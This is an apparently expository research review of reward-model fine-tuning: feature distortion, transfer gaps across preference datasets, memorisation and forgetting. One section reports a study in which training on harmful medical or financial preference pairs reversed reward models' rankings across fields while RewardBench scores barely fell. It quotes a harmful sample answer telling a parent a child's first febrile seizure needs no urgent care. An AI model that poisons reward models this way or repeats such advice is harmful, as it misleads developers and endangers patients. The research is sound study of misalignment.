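A new reward head usually starts with random weights, so early in training its weight vector w is mostly unrelated to response quality. The loss still moves the activations along w, which could damage useful features of the pretrained network before the head has learned anything.

The argument comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which studied image classifiers. Its theory covers a two-layer linear network, where a matrix B turns an input x into features and a head v turns the features into an output, vᵀBx. Training changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so an input at right angles to all of them keeps its original features. But the head adapts to the changed features of the training inputs, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

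A toy example has one feature and two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). For both inputs, the pretrained feature is 1 and the correct output is 2. The training data contain only (1, 0).

- Training the head alone moves it to 2. The outputs are then 2 and 2, and both are correct.
- Training the head and the feature together in very small steps, with the head starting at 0, ends with a head of 1.25 and a feature of 1.60 for (1, 0). Their product is 2, as required. But the feature for (0, 1) is still 1, so its output is 1.25. The head never exceeds 1.25 during training, so stopping early would not help.
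- Training the head alone first and everything afterwards also gives 2 and 2. Once the head has reached 2, the training error is zero and the feature has no reason to change.

Kumar and colleagues tested these three methods on ten image benchmarks that included test images unlike the training images. Full fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 85% on familiar images and 59% on unfamiliar ones. Training only the head reached 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network improved on full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less. But full fine-tuning did better than training only the head when the pretrained features were worse or when the familiar and unfamiliar images were very similar.

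Head-first training would probably protect a reward model less than it protects the network in the example. The theory uses squared error, which can reach zero, but the preference loss is always above zero, so gradients still reach the layers below the head even when the head is well trained.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) applies the argument about random heads to reward models but uses a different remedy. It keeps the original unembedding matrix next to the reward head and adds a text-generation loss so that the shared activations remain usable for generating text. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) also trains a reward head on a language model, and limits how far the model moves from its starting point so that it keeps its earlier abilities. Both methods restrain the network instead of training the head first. Tests of head-first training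 on reward models are hard to find. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the head-first stage, then compare the change in activations and the accuracy on other preference datasets.

### Which layers change

Le and colleagues measured how much preference training changes the activations in each layer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, using preference labels from a smaller reward model, and compared its activations with those of the pretrained model. The CKA and CCA distances were largest in the middle and final layers, which Le and colleagues expected because these layers are closer to the reward head. They plot the distances as curves without giving numerical values, so the amount of change is hard to compare with other studies.

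The distances were measured from the pretrained language model, so they do not show what a second round of preference training would do to a reward model that already works. Le and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of three fine-tuned models, but not on those of the pretrained model. Without that baseline, the probe results are useful for comparing training methods but cannot show what information fine-tuning removed.

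A large distance in the final layers may also come from weight changes in earlier layers. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned five language models on five datasets each, restored small groups of neighbouring layers to their weights from before fine-tuning, and measured how much the test loss rose. For a given model, the ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87. The average was 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Le and colleagues started from.

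Liu and colleagues could also largely predict this ranking of layers before fine-tuning. They computed CKA between neighbouring layers of the same model, and replacing the layers that differed most from their neighbours tended to do the most damage later. Among the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, these differences were concentrated between layers 8 and 14, with very little after layer 15. The prediction failed for a Llama model without chat training. All of these models learned to write text from example answers. If reward models behave like the chat models, much of the distance in the final layers could originate in the middle of the network, and where it originates could depend more on the model than on the preference dataset.

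The training data can still affect how much fine-tuning changes the early layers. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, trained an image network with four convolutional blocks and then fine-tuned it on various sets of labels. With the original labels, CKA showed hardly any change in the early layers. With completely random labels, the early layers changed considerably, and the network's activations ended up closer to those of the untrained network than to those of the pretrained one. Preference datasets with many contradictory labels might have a similar effect on a reward model, but results from such a small image network are weak evidence for that.

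### Harmful advice and politeness in trained reward models

Researchers can study further preference training without the effects of a random head by starting with a reward model whose head is already trained. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two such models from Skywork, one based on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B, both already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They wanted to know whether the effects of training on harmful preferences in one narrow field would spread to other fields. Researchers had already observed this effect, called emergent misalignment, in language models that generate text.

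Each harmful training set contained 1,000 pairs about either medical or financial advice. One answer in each pair was sound, the other was plausible but harmful, and the label marked the harmful one as preferred. In one medical example, a parent asks about a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer tells the parent to have the child examined that day, and the harmful answer says there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department.

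A control run used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as preferred. Before this training, the Llama model scored the politer answer higher in only 40% of pairs, so the control run also required it to learn something new.

The main runs used rank-32 LoRA with a fully trainable head and made one pass through the data, in 63 steps. Puri and Prakash tested the reward models on 799 pairs of sound and harmful answers from eight fields of advice. A different language model wrote these pairs, so it is unlikely that the reward models had only learned the writing style of the training data. The margins in this table are the sound answer's score minus the harmful answer's score. The angles compare the two answers' final activations at the scored token.

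| Model | Further training | Prefers the harmful answer | Mean margin | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0% | 37.1 | 27.6° |
| Llama | Politeness (control) | 9.5% | 3.0 | 4.0° |
| Llama | Harmful medical | 87.6% | −2.6 | 3.5° |
| Llama | Harmful financial | 97.6% | −3.6 | 4.0° |
| Qwen | None | 0% | 20.7 | 31.3° |
| Qwen | Politeness (control) | 7.3% | 3.1 | 8.0° |
| Qwen | Harmful medical | 91.5% | −2.7 | 11.8° |
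| Qwen | Harmful financial | 95.7% | −2.9 | 11.7° |

Puri and Prakash give the total for the Llama model with financial training as 97.6% in one table and 95.5% in others. The eight individual fields average 97.6%, so 95.5% appears to be an error.

All runs reduced the margin and the angle sharply, but only the harmful data reversed most of the rankings. The reversal extended to the seven fields absent from the training data, where the Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of pairs after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The effect was much weaker on 800 pairs with more open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these, the Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training, compared with 0.1% after politeness training.

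Nearly every row in the table comes from a single training run. Puri and Prakash repeated one run with 1,500 pairs and saw the same pattern. Both models come from the same developer, and language models wrote all of the training and test pairs. The difference between the control and the harmful runs is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but other reward models may react differently.

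### The control also forgot

The politeness training did not favor harmful advice, but the Llama model's accuracy on pairs of sound and harmful advice still fell from 100% to 90.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced a similar angle and a larger drop in accuracy, with the model choosing the harmful answer in 19.4% of pairs.

Uniform shrinking of the margins cannot explain this loss, because it would have left the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation unchanged. That ratio fell from 2.8 before the politeness training to 1.3 after it. For a normal distribution, a ratio of 1.3 puts about 9% of margins below zero, close to the 9.5% that Puri and Prakash observed. Besides producing scores on a smaller scale, the model had therefore lost some of its ability to separate sound from harmful answers.

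Differences in style may explain part of this loss. The politer answers in the training data were 29% longer on average, tended to be less specific, contained 37% more hedging words, and had an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, while the other answers never had one. In the test set, the harmful answers contained more hedging than the sound ones, and the control model's margins correlated more strongly with this difference than the original model's did (rank correlation of 0.26 versus 0.07).

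### What collapses at the scored token

The reward head barely changed. Its direction turned by less than half a degree in every run with reported angles, and in the Llama model its length fell from 0.992 to about 0.990. With activations about 145 units long and 3.5° apart, a change of this size would change a margin by less than 0.1 points. Changes in the activations therefore account for almost all of the change in the scores.

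Puri and Prakash attribute the head's stability to the optimisation because the head was free to move. But their optimiser, a version of Adam, normally changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. The learning rate started at 10⁻⁵ and fell over 63 steps, so the head could have turned by little more than 1° whatever the data. Puri and Prakash acknowledge that longer training or a higher learning rate might give a different result.

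The activations changed direction but kept their length, partly because Llama and Qwen models rescale the final activation before the head uses it. In the original Llama model, the average sound answer was at 77.9° to the head and the average harmful answer at 92.8°. An angle below 90° gives a positive score. The politeness training reduced the difference from 14.9° to 1.2°. Harmful training reversed it, with harmful answers 1.0° closer to the head than sound ones after medical training and 1.4° closer after financial training.

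Much of the difference between sound and harmful answers that fine-tuning removed had no direct effect on their scores. If the original Llama model had scored the two kinds of answer equally but kept all their other differences, their activations would still have been more than 20° apart. After fine-tuning, the total angle was about 4°. Nothing in the preference loss directly favors removing differences that the head does not use.

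The effect was much weaker away from the scored token. With activations averaged over all tokens of a response, the angle in the Llama model fell only from 28.9° to between 22.3° and 23.9°, so a study that compared averaged activations would have missed most of the change.

CKA could also understate the change, because it ignores uniform scaling. Judging by the activation lengths Puri and Prakash report, the spread of the Llama model's activations around the averages for sound and harmful answers shrank to roughly 20–30% of its original size. Medical training hardly reduced this spread in the Qwen model, so the smaller angle there came mainly from sound and harmful answers moving closer together.

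### Why the margins shrink before they reverse

At step 10 of 63, the margins had already shrunk, but the models still ranked most pairs correctly. The Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 8.1% of pairs during medical training and 3.3% during financial training, with mean margins of 8.3 and 9.1. The Qwen model did so in less than 1% of pairs in both cases. Puri and Prakash report 70% compression along the head for the Llama model by this point, but its margins imply 75–78%. They conclude that narrow training first compresses the activations, and the content of the data then determines whether the ranking reverses.

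For the harmful runs, this order is partly unavoidable, because a margin that goes from 37 to −3 has to pass through small positive values. Shrinking the margins also lowers the loss far more than changing the ranking does. With the harmful answer labelled as preferred, a pair with a margin of 37 in favour of the sound answer has a loss of about 37. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, so about 98% of the possible reduction comes before the ranking changes. After that, the slope of the loss quickly becomes small, which may be why the margins stopped near −3.

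The control is more informative because its labels have nothing to do with harmful advice. One possible explanation is that the model initially ranked 60% of the control's training pairs in the wrong order. Shrinking all margins lowers the loss on these pairs before the model has learned to recognise politeness.

Another possible explanation is the penalty that all runs included to keep scores centred on zero. In its common form, this penalty is the square of the sum of a pair's two scores, multiplied by a coefficient, which was 0.01 in these runs. The reported angles and lengths imply that sound answers in the test set scored about 30 on average in the original Llama model. For two such answers, the penalty would be 0.01 × 60² = 36, far more than the preference loss of 0.69 for a pair with equal scores. After the politeness training, the average score of sound answers was about 0.1. The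 preference loss depends only on the difference between a pair's scores, so it does not directly explain this fall.

Puri and Prakash describe the compression as an artefact of narrow fine-tuning. The centring penalty may have caused part of it, and a control run without the penalty would show how much. Puri and Prakash propose a different test, training on harmful preferences while keeping the margins large, which would show whether a reversal requires compression.

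### Small losses on a standard benchmark

The reversed models still did well on RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a reward model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The Llama model's overall score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after financial training and to 78.5% after medical training. Both results were still above the unmodified Qwen model's 77.9%. The Qwen model lost 3.1 points after financial training and 3.5 after medical training.

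| RewardBench 2 category, Llama | Before | After financial training | After medical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.4% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Focus | 98.4% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | 78.1% | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| Precise instruction following | 65.3% | 55.6% | 53.4% |
| Safety | 96.3% | 89.8% | 85.3% |
| Ties | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.1% |

A developer who saw only the overall score would have little reason to suspect that the model now usually prefers harmful advice. Even the safety category fell by only 6.6 and 11.0 points. The models apparently learned to prefer a particular kind of plausible bad advice, and this preference did not extend to most of the benchmark's safety questions. Scores for precise instruction following, which has no obvious connection to harmful advice, fell by almost as much or more.

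The accuracy results cover only the harmful runs, so they do not show how much of the loss fine-tuning on any 1,000 pairs would have caused. The spread of the Llama model's benchmark scores shrank by a factor of 3 to 6 in all LoRA runs, including the politeness control. On safety questions, it shrank 1.4 to 1.5 times as much after harmful training as in the control, but the runs were much more similar in the other categories.

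### The same pairs in language models

Puri and Prakash also used the harmful pairs to train the two language models that the reward models were built from. They used either DPO, which uses both answers in a pair, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer without showing it the rejected one. They then measured how often each language model gave the harmful answer a higher average probability per token.

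| Starting model | Before | After SFT | After DPO | Reward model after the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.8% | 54.2–56.1% | 66.8–71.2% | 87.6–97.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5% | 46.3–47.4% | 30.0–30.9% | 91.5–95.7% |

On this basis, Puri and Prakash describe reward models as more vulnerable to preference reversal than language models. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because training directly adjusts a reward model's score, whereas a language model's average token probability also depends on wording and fluency. Also, before training, the reward models never chose the harmful answer, while the language models chose it in almost a quarter of pairs.

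Inside the models, DPO increased the angle between sound and harmful answers from 19.0° to more than 50° in Llama and from 18.9° to about 26° in Qwen. SFT reduced the angle to 8–9° in Llama and hardly changed it in Qwen. DPO and reward-model training use losses of the same form, but DPO sums log-probabilities over every token in the response, while the reward model's score is computed from the scored token alone.

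Puri and Prakash conclude that preferences can reverse without compression. Their evidence comes from the Llama model, because the Qwen model still preferred the sound answer in about 70% of pairs after DPO. But the change in the Llama model's preferences did not carry over to the text it wrote. After DPO, none of its 800 answers to open-ended questions counted as misaligned, compared with 1.2% to 8% of answers after SFT.

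## Accuracy on other preference datasets after training on one

Puri and Prakash retrained reward models that already ranked sound advice above harmful advice. Most transfer studies instead start with a language model, train it on one preference dataset, and test it on others. The transfer gap is usually several points, even when both datasets compare responses on the same quality, such as helpfulness.

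### Six datasets and two model families

Le and colleagues compared six public datasets in a study of weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. The setup imitates a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. For each dataset, they trained three kinds of reward model:

- The teacher is a small model that learned from the original labels of half the training pairs.
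- The student is a larger model that learned from the other half, with the teacher's predicted probabilities in place of the original labels.
- The comparison model has the same architecture as the student but learned from original labels.

The teachers were a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. The students and comparison models each had 8 billion. Lengths in the table are average token counts.

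| Dataset | Training pairs | Prompt length | Preferred response length | Preferred response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 115,396 | 162 | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | 17,708 | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | 53,748 | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 42,254 | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | 7,862 | 137 | 47 | 34% |

The labels also come from different procedures. People chose the better of two responses for Anthropic's datasets, several annotators graded each comparison in HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback on several scales. The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF mark the safer response, while those in RAIL are based on several criteria for responsible AI.

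Le and colleagues tested each model on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category, without any training on the new data. They did not test helpfulness models on harmlessness data, or the reverse.

### Gains over the teacher

Three of the study's metrics compare a student with its teacher. A_w(S, T) is the accuracy on dataset T of a teacher trained on dataset S, and A_m(S, T) is the accuracy of that teacher's student on T.

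- Weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) is the student's gain on the source dataset: A_m(S, S) − A_w(S, S).
- Absolute out-of-distribution gain (AOG) is its gain on a target dataset: A_m(S, T) − A_w(S, T).
- Net transfer score (NTS) subtracts any loss on the source from the gain on the target: AOG − max(0, A_w(S, S) − A_m(S, S)).

The Llama teacher trained on HelpSteer3 scored 74.03% on that dataset and 52.96% on Anthropic Helpful. Its student scored 75.74% and 54.42%, so WRG is 1.71 and both AOG and NTS are 1.46. A second student, trained with an extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions, scored 71.91% and 61.02%, which gives a WRG of −2.12, an AOG of 8.06 and an NTS of 5.94.

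A model can have a positive AOG and still transfer poorly. The first student was only 4.42 points better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, and its AOG is positive because the teacher did even worse. None of the three metrics measures the transfer gap, because that requires a model trained on the target dataset.

### Accuracy by source and target

The comparison models allow a direct measurement of the transfer gap, because all of them learned from original labels. These are the accuracies of the Llama models on the helpfulness datasets:

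| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.76% | 72.64% | 71.47% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.26% | 64.67% | 77.31% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 11.66 points lower than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself, losing about half of that model's advantage over guessing. The Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 58.40%. Always choosing the longer response would score about 59%, so neither model trained on HelpSteer3 did much better than this crude rule.

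Le and colleagues also had Llama students choose the best of four UltraFeedback responses, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The student trained on UltraFeedback was right 53.55% of the time, compared with 45.17% for the student trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.18% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. These gaps of 8 to 9 points are larger than the 6 to 7 points that separated the same students when choosing between two responses.

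*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* includes a newer comparison with larger gaps. HH is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data combined, and Skywork is a collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The accuracies are those of the *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* baselines, standard reward models trained for one pass:

| Trained on | HH | Skywork | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
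| HH | 72.2% | 74.0% | 71.1% |
| Skywork | 61.9% | 92.6% | 71.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.1% | 82.6% | 81.1% |

The average transfer gap here is 12.1 points. Transfer is also asymmetric, with accuracy falling 14.1 points from UltraFeedback to HH and 10.0 points in the opposite direction. Le and colleagues' models follow the same pattern. Llama loses 7.97 points from UltraFeedback to Anthropic Helpful and 5.84 in the other direction, while Qwen loses 8.32 and 2.20.

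Noisy labels make accuracy gaps between models on Anthropic's data look smaller than they are. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites annotator agreement of only about 63% on these data. By the same calculation as for Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, an ideal model could match at most about 75.5% of single labels. If the other 24.5% are wrong at random, a correct ranking is marked wrong 24.5% of the time and an incorrect one is marked right equally often, so the measured gap between two models is 51% of the true gap. The 11.66-point gap would be about 23 points on clean labels.

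### When another dataset is the better teacher

On the harmlessness datasets, training on the target was not always best. These are again the Llama models trained on original labels:

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.54% | 92.64% | 90.24% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.88% | 89.28% | 81.19% |
| RAIL | 70.23% | 96.48% | 91.06% |

The model trained on RAIL scored 7.20 points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, although RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. Sampling error cannot explain a difference this large on 1,222 test pairs, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern, with 95.34% for the RAIL model and 88.05% for the PKU-SafeRLHF model. On RAIL, the PKU-SafeRLHF model scored 9.87 points lower than the RAIL model.

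The original training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF may be part of the reason. Llama students trained on a small teacher's labels scored 90.83% on this dataset, while the comparison model scored 89.28%. The student reached 93.86% with labels that the small model chose after reading reasons written by the large pretrained model. Errors in the original training labels, or overfitting from three passes through them, could explain both results. The test labels seem quite consistent, since one model matched 96.48% of them.

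A target-trained model is therefore a reference point, not an upper limit. The gap averages 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. All four cases with PKU-SafeRLHF as the target have negative gaps, and excluding them raises the harmlessness average to 5.9.

### Splitting the gap

A student tested on a new dataset has two disadvantages, because it learned from the wrong dataset and from a weaker model's labels. Le and colleagues separate the two by inserting the comparison model trained on the source's original labels:

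total gap = (target-trained − source-trained on original labels) + (source-trained on original labels − source-trained on teacher's labels)

For the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the three accuracies are 72.64%, 60.98% and 54.42%. The change of dataset accounts for 11.66 points of the 18.22-point gap, and the teacher's labels account for the other 6.56.

This example is extreme. Averaged over 24 combinations of source, target and model family, the total loss under plain training is 6.37 points. Of that loss, 5.22 points remain with the original source labels, and the other 1.15 come from the teacher's labels. In 9 of the 24 combinations, students that learned from the teacher's labels did better on the target than the comparison model. More than half of the net loss from the teacher's labels occurred in the four combinations with HelpSteer3 as the source.

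The teacher's labels also lowered accuracy by 1.01 points on the source's own test pairs, so an extra loss of 1.15 points on other datasets is little evidence that weak labels damage transfer in particular. Le and colleagues' method of keeping activations close to those of the pretrained model reduced the part of the gap due to weak labels to 0.23 points, but most of the gap does not depend on weak labels.

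### Prompts and lengths

The remaining gap may exist because a reward model does worse on texts unlike those it trained on. Average length gives a rough test of this. Each target has two possible sources, and the source whose preferred responses are closer in average length to the target's should produce the more accurate model. This holds for all six targets with Llama and for five of the six with Qwen.

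But prompt length predicts the better source just as often as response length does, in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The two predictions differ only for UltraFeedback, where HelpSteer3 is closer in response length and Anthropic Helpful is closer in prompt length. On UltraFeedback, the Llama model did better when trained on HelpSteer3 (73.50% versus 71.47%), while the Qwen model did better when trained on Anthropic Helpful (75.23% versus 71.88%). Other properties that vary with length, such as topic or writing style, could produce the same ranking of sources.

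A simple preference for longer or shorter responses is unlikely to explain the gaps by itself. The preferred response is longer in more than half the pairs in each of the three helpfulness datasets, but in fewer than half in each of the three harmlessness datasets. A reward model that had learned only to favour longer or shorter responses could apply that preference to other datasets in the same category, but it would usually choose the wrong response in the other category.

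### Conflicting labelling rules

A reward model that has learned one dataset's labelling rule perfectly will still misrank every pair on which another dataset's rule disagrees.

The best-known case is Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how the two sets were collected separately. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful response for the first set, while for the second they wrote prompts likely to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmless response. The original paper on these data, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), discusses the tension between the two aims in reinforcement learning.

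The UltraFeedback model scored 58.1% on HH, which allows a rough estimate of the effect on a reward model. If half the test pairs are about harmlessness and the model matches the 64.67% that Le and colleagues' Llama model scored on helpfulness, its accuracy on harmlessness would be about 52%, close to guessing. The estimate is lower if harmlessness pairs make up less than half. It combines two studies with different training procedures, so it could easily be off by several points.

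A reward model can handle conflicting rules if the prompt shows which one applies. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models can use such information. They wrote prompts that each made a different candidate response the only suitable one, and added two paraphrases of every prompt. The best of 24 reward models chose the right response only 49.27% of the time, so existing models often fail to adapt their scores to the prompt.

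### Gaps without any internal change

A transfer gap can arise even when training leaves the language model unchanged. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained only linear reward heads on frozen activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each head was trained on 10,000 pairs, and all were tested on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabeled by a strong Skywork reward model.

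| Head trained on | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 74.0% | 3.30 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% | 0.85 |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 78.4% | 15.14 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 8.96 |

The gaps range from 3.8 to 8.2 points, similar to many gaps in fully trained models. Representation change cannot have caused them, because the frozen activations are identical in all four cases. Internal changes may still add to the gap when the whole network trains, since different test labels and training data prevent an exact comparison with Le and colleagues' results.

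Connectivity measures how well the training pairs determine the scores that matter in the test. It is the smallest value of a ratio over all pairs of scoring rules that the head could learn. The ratio is the mean squared difference between the two rules' margins on the training pairs, divided by the variance of the difference between their scores on test responses to the same prompt.

In a hypothetical example, every preferred response in the training data has one more correct step and one more paragraph than the rejected response. A rule that counts steps and a rule that counts paragraphs give the same margins on these pairs, but they would score test responses with many paragraphs and few correct steps differently. The training pairs cannot determine which rule is right, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not help.

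HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have low connectivity, which fits their poor results, but the order of the four datasets by connectivity does not match their order by results. SHP has the highest connectivity and still does worse than UltraFeedback, which the paper attributes to SHP's smaller reward margins. PKU-SafeRLHF has by far the lowest connectivity but does slightly better than HH-RLHF. Four datasets are too few to show how much of the gap in results connectivity explains.

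### What reward models memorise

Step counts and paragraph counts are easy to tell apart, but real datasets contain less obvious shortcuts. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for them in two datasets that record who wrote each prompt and chose the response. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models in the first turn of each conversation. Their English subset of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs, and a single language model wrote all the responses.

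They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Every user's pairs were in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. For each pair, they computed

memorisation = (average probability of the correct order if seen) − (average probability if unseen)

If the 20 models give the preferred response an average probability of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.4, memorisation is 0.5. The study then trained a small network to predict these quantities from properties of the two responses and the user, and measured each group of properties' contribution to the predictions. Larger values in the table mean a larger contribution.

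| Dataset and property | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM: difference in user ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM: length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Community Alignment: agreement among users | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Community Alignment: user characteristics | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community Alignment: length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

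In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model wrote the response. The reward models' input did not include that model's name, so they must have inferred it from the writing style. They gave higher scores to largely the same models that users preferred, and had to memorise pairs in which a usually less popular model won. Scoring responses by which model wrote them works well on held-out pairs from PRISM but would be of little use on a dataset with responses from other models.

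On Community Alignment, reward models were much less accurate on unseen pairs for users with at most secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between them and other users in their English or topics. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which suggests that the models had learned something specific to how the dataset was collected.

The reward models relied more on length and complexity for unseen pairs than for seen ones. They ranked new pairs correctly when the preferred response was longer or more complex, and tended to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, they also generalised easily to preferences for responses that complied with the request but had to memorise preferences for refusals, which would seriously reduce their accuracy on harmlessness data.

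Pairs with a large difference in user ratings were especially easy for models that had seen them, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models waste capacity by memorising easy pairs. This rating result needs more caution, however, because the training loss for PRISM included the rating difference, which could produce part of the pattern. The loss for Community Alignment did not include the rating difference, and agreement among users was still the strongest predictor there.

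These results are all associations, and each pair's unseen value comes from only five models. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The main models trained for three passes, but accuracy on unseen users peaked after the first, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% by the end. Le and colleagues also trained for three passes, so overfitting may have affected their results too.

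Verhoeven and colleagues tested on new users from the same dataset, so they did not measure how much these shortcuts reduce accuracy on another dataset. Their results show that a reward model can learn dataset-specific cues from preference training, but not that such cues caused the gaps in Le and colleagues' study.

### Separating the causes

Three datasets in a category give only three pairs to compare, too few to tell which of the datasets' many differences explains the results. Several properties can fit the results equally well, as prompt length and response length do. Adding a second model family doesn't solve this, because it repeats the same comparisons. The experiment with frozen activations removes differences in training size and in how much the model changes internally, but its training sets still differ in prompts, responses and labelling rules.

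Changing one property at a time would be more informative. To test the effect of the labelling rule, annotators could relabel the Anthropic Helpful test pairs under HelpSteer3's instructions. If the HelpSteer3 model's accuracy then rose from 61% to nearly 80%, its accuracy on its own dataset, the difference in labelling would explain most of the gap. If accuracy stayed near 61% and the new labels were reliable, the model would be making these errors even under the instructions used to label its training data. The cause would then have to be the prompts and responses or what the model had learned from HelpSteer3.

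## Forgetting when preference datasets are learned in sequence

Le and colleagues' reward models each learned a single preference dataset, so they had no earlier dataset to forget. Measuring forgetting takes two rounds of training on the same model:

1. Train the model on dataset A, then test it on A and B.
2. Continue training on B alone, then test on both again.
3. Start afresh and repeat the experiment in the opposite order.

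The reversed run shows whether the loss depends on which dataset comes last. Halfway through, it also produces a model trained only on B, whose accuracy on A shows how well a model does on A without training on it.

### Controls

The most important control is a model trained jointly on the same pairs from both datasets, shuffled together. In the invented example with datasets A and B, accuracy on A fell from 75% to 68% after training on B. If the joint model scores 74% on A and 73% on B, a single model can learn both datasets, and the loss comes from leaving A out of the second round. If the joint model also scores only 68% on A, the two datasets are hard to combine in any order.

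Researchers also need to check whether the datasets require opposite answers. Two datasets rarely contain the same pairs, so searching for identical pairs with opposite labels finds few conflicts. It is better to have annotators relabel some of A's test pairs under B's instructions. An easier check is to train a model only on B and test it on A. A score clearly below 50% is a warning sign, because something the model learned from B must be making it choose the wrong answers.

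Both rounds of training should be repeated with several random seeds. Chance differences from the first round carry over into the second, so repeating only the second would understate the variation in results.

### Shrunken margins, changed preferences and lost ability

Suppose a reward model learns harmlessness preferences and then helpfulness preferences. In one harmlessness test pair, a user asks how to open a bicycle lock without the key. The preferred response recommends a locksmith, and the rejected one explains how to cut the lock. After harmlessness training, the model scores the preferred response higher by a margin of 1.5.

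If the margin is 0.4 after the second round, the model still ranks the pair correctly, but by a smaller margin than before. If it is −0.8, the model ranks the pair incorrectly. It may still represent which response is more cautious but score caution lower than before. It may also have stopped representing the difference, in which case its ranking of such pairs depends on other features.

One pair cannot distinguish a changed preference from a lost ability, but a whole test set can. In this invented example, researchers train a new linear probe on A's labels at each checkpoint:

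| State of the model | Mean margin on A | Accuracy on A | Probe accuracy on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | 1.5 | 75% | 76% |
| Shrunken margins | 0.4 | 75% | 76% |
| Changed preference | −0.8 | 35% | 76% |
| Lost ability | 0.0 | 51% | 52% |

A model with 35% accuracy must still detect the difference between the two responses, because otherwise its accuracy would be about 50%. Real models will often show a mixture of these effects.

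Forgetting can reasonably be called catastrophic if accuracy on A falls steeply, to about the level of a model that never trained on A, while a model trained on both datasets together shows no such drop. Without the joint model for comparison, the drop could mean that the model has adopted B's labelling rule.

### How DPO defines a reward

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed study so far of sequential preference training. It uses DPO, so its models have no reward head, and the reward is implicit in the probabilities the models give to responses.

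The idea comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives response y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

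The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin. DPO then applies the usual preference loss to this margin.

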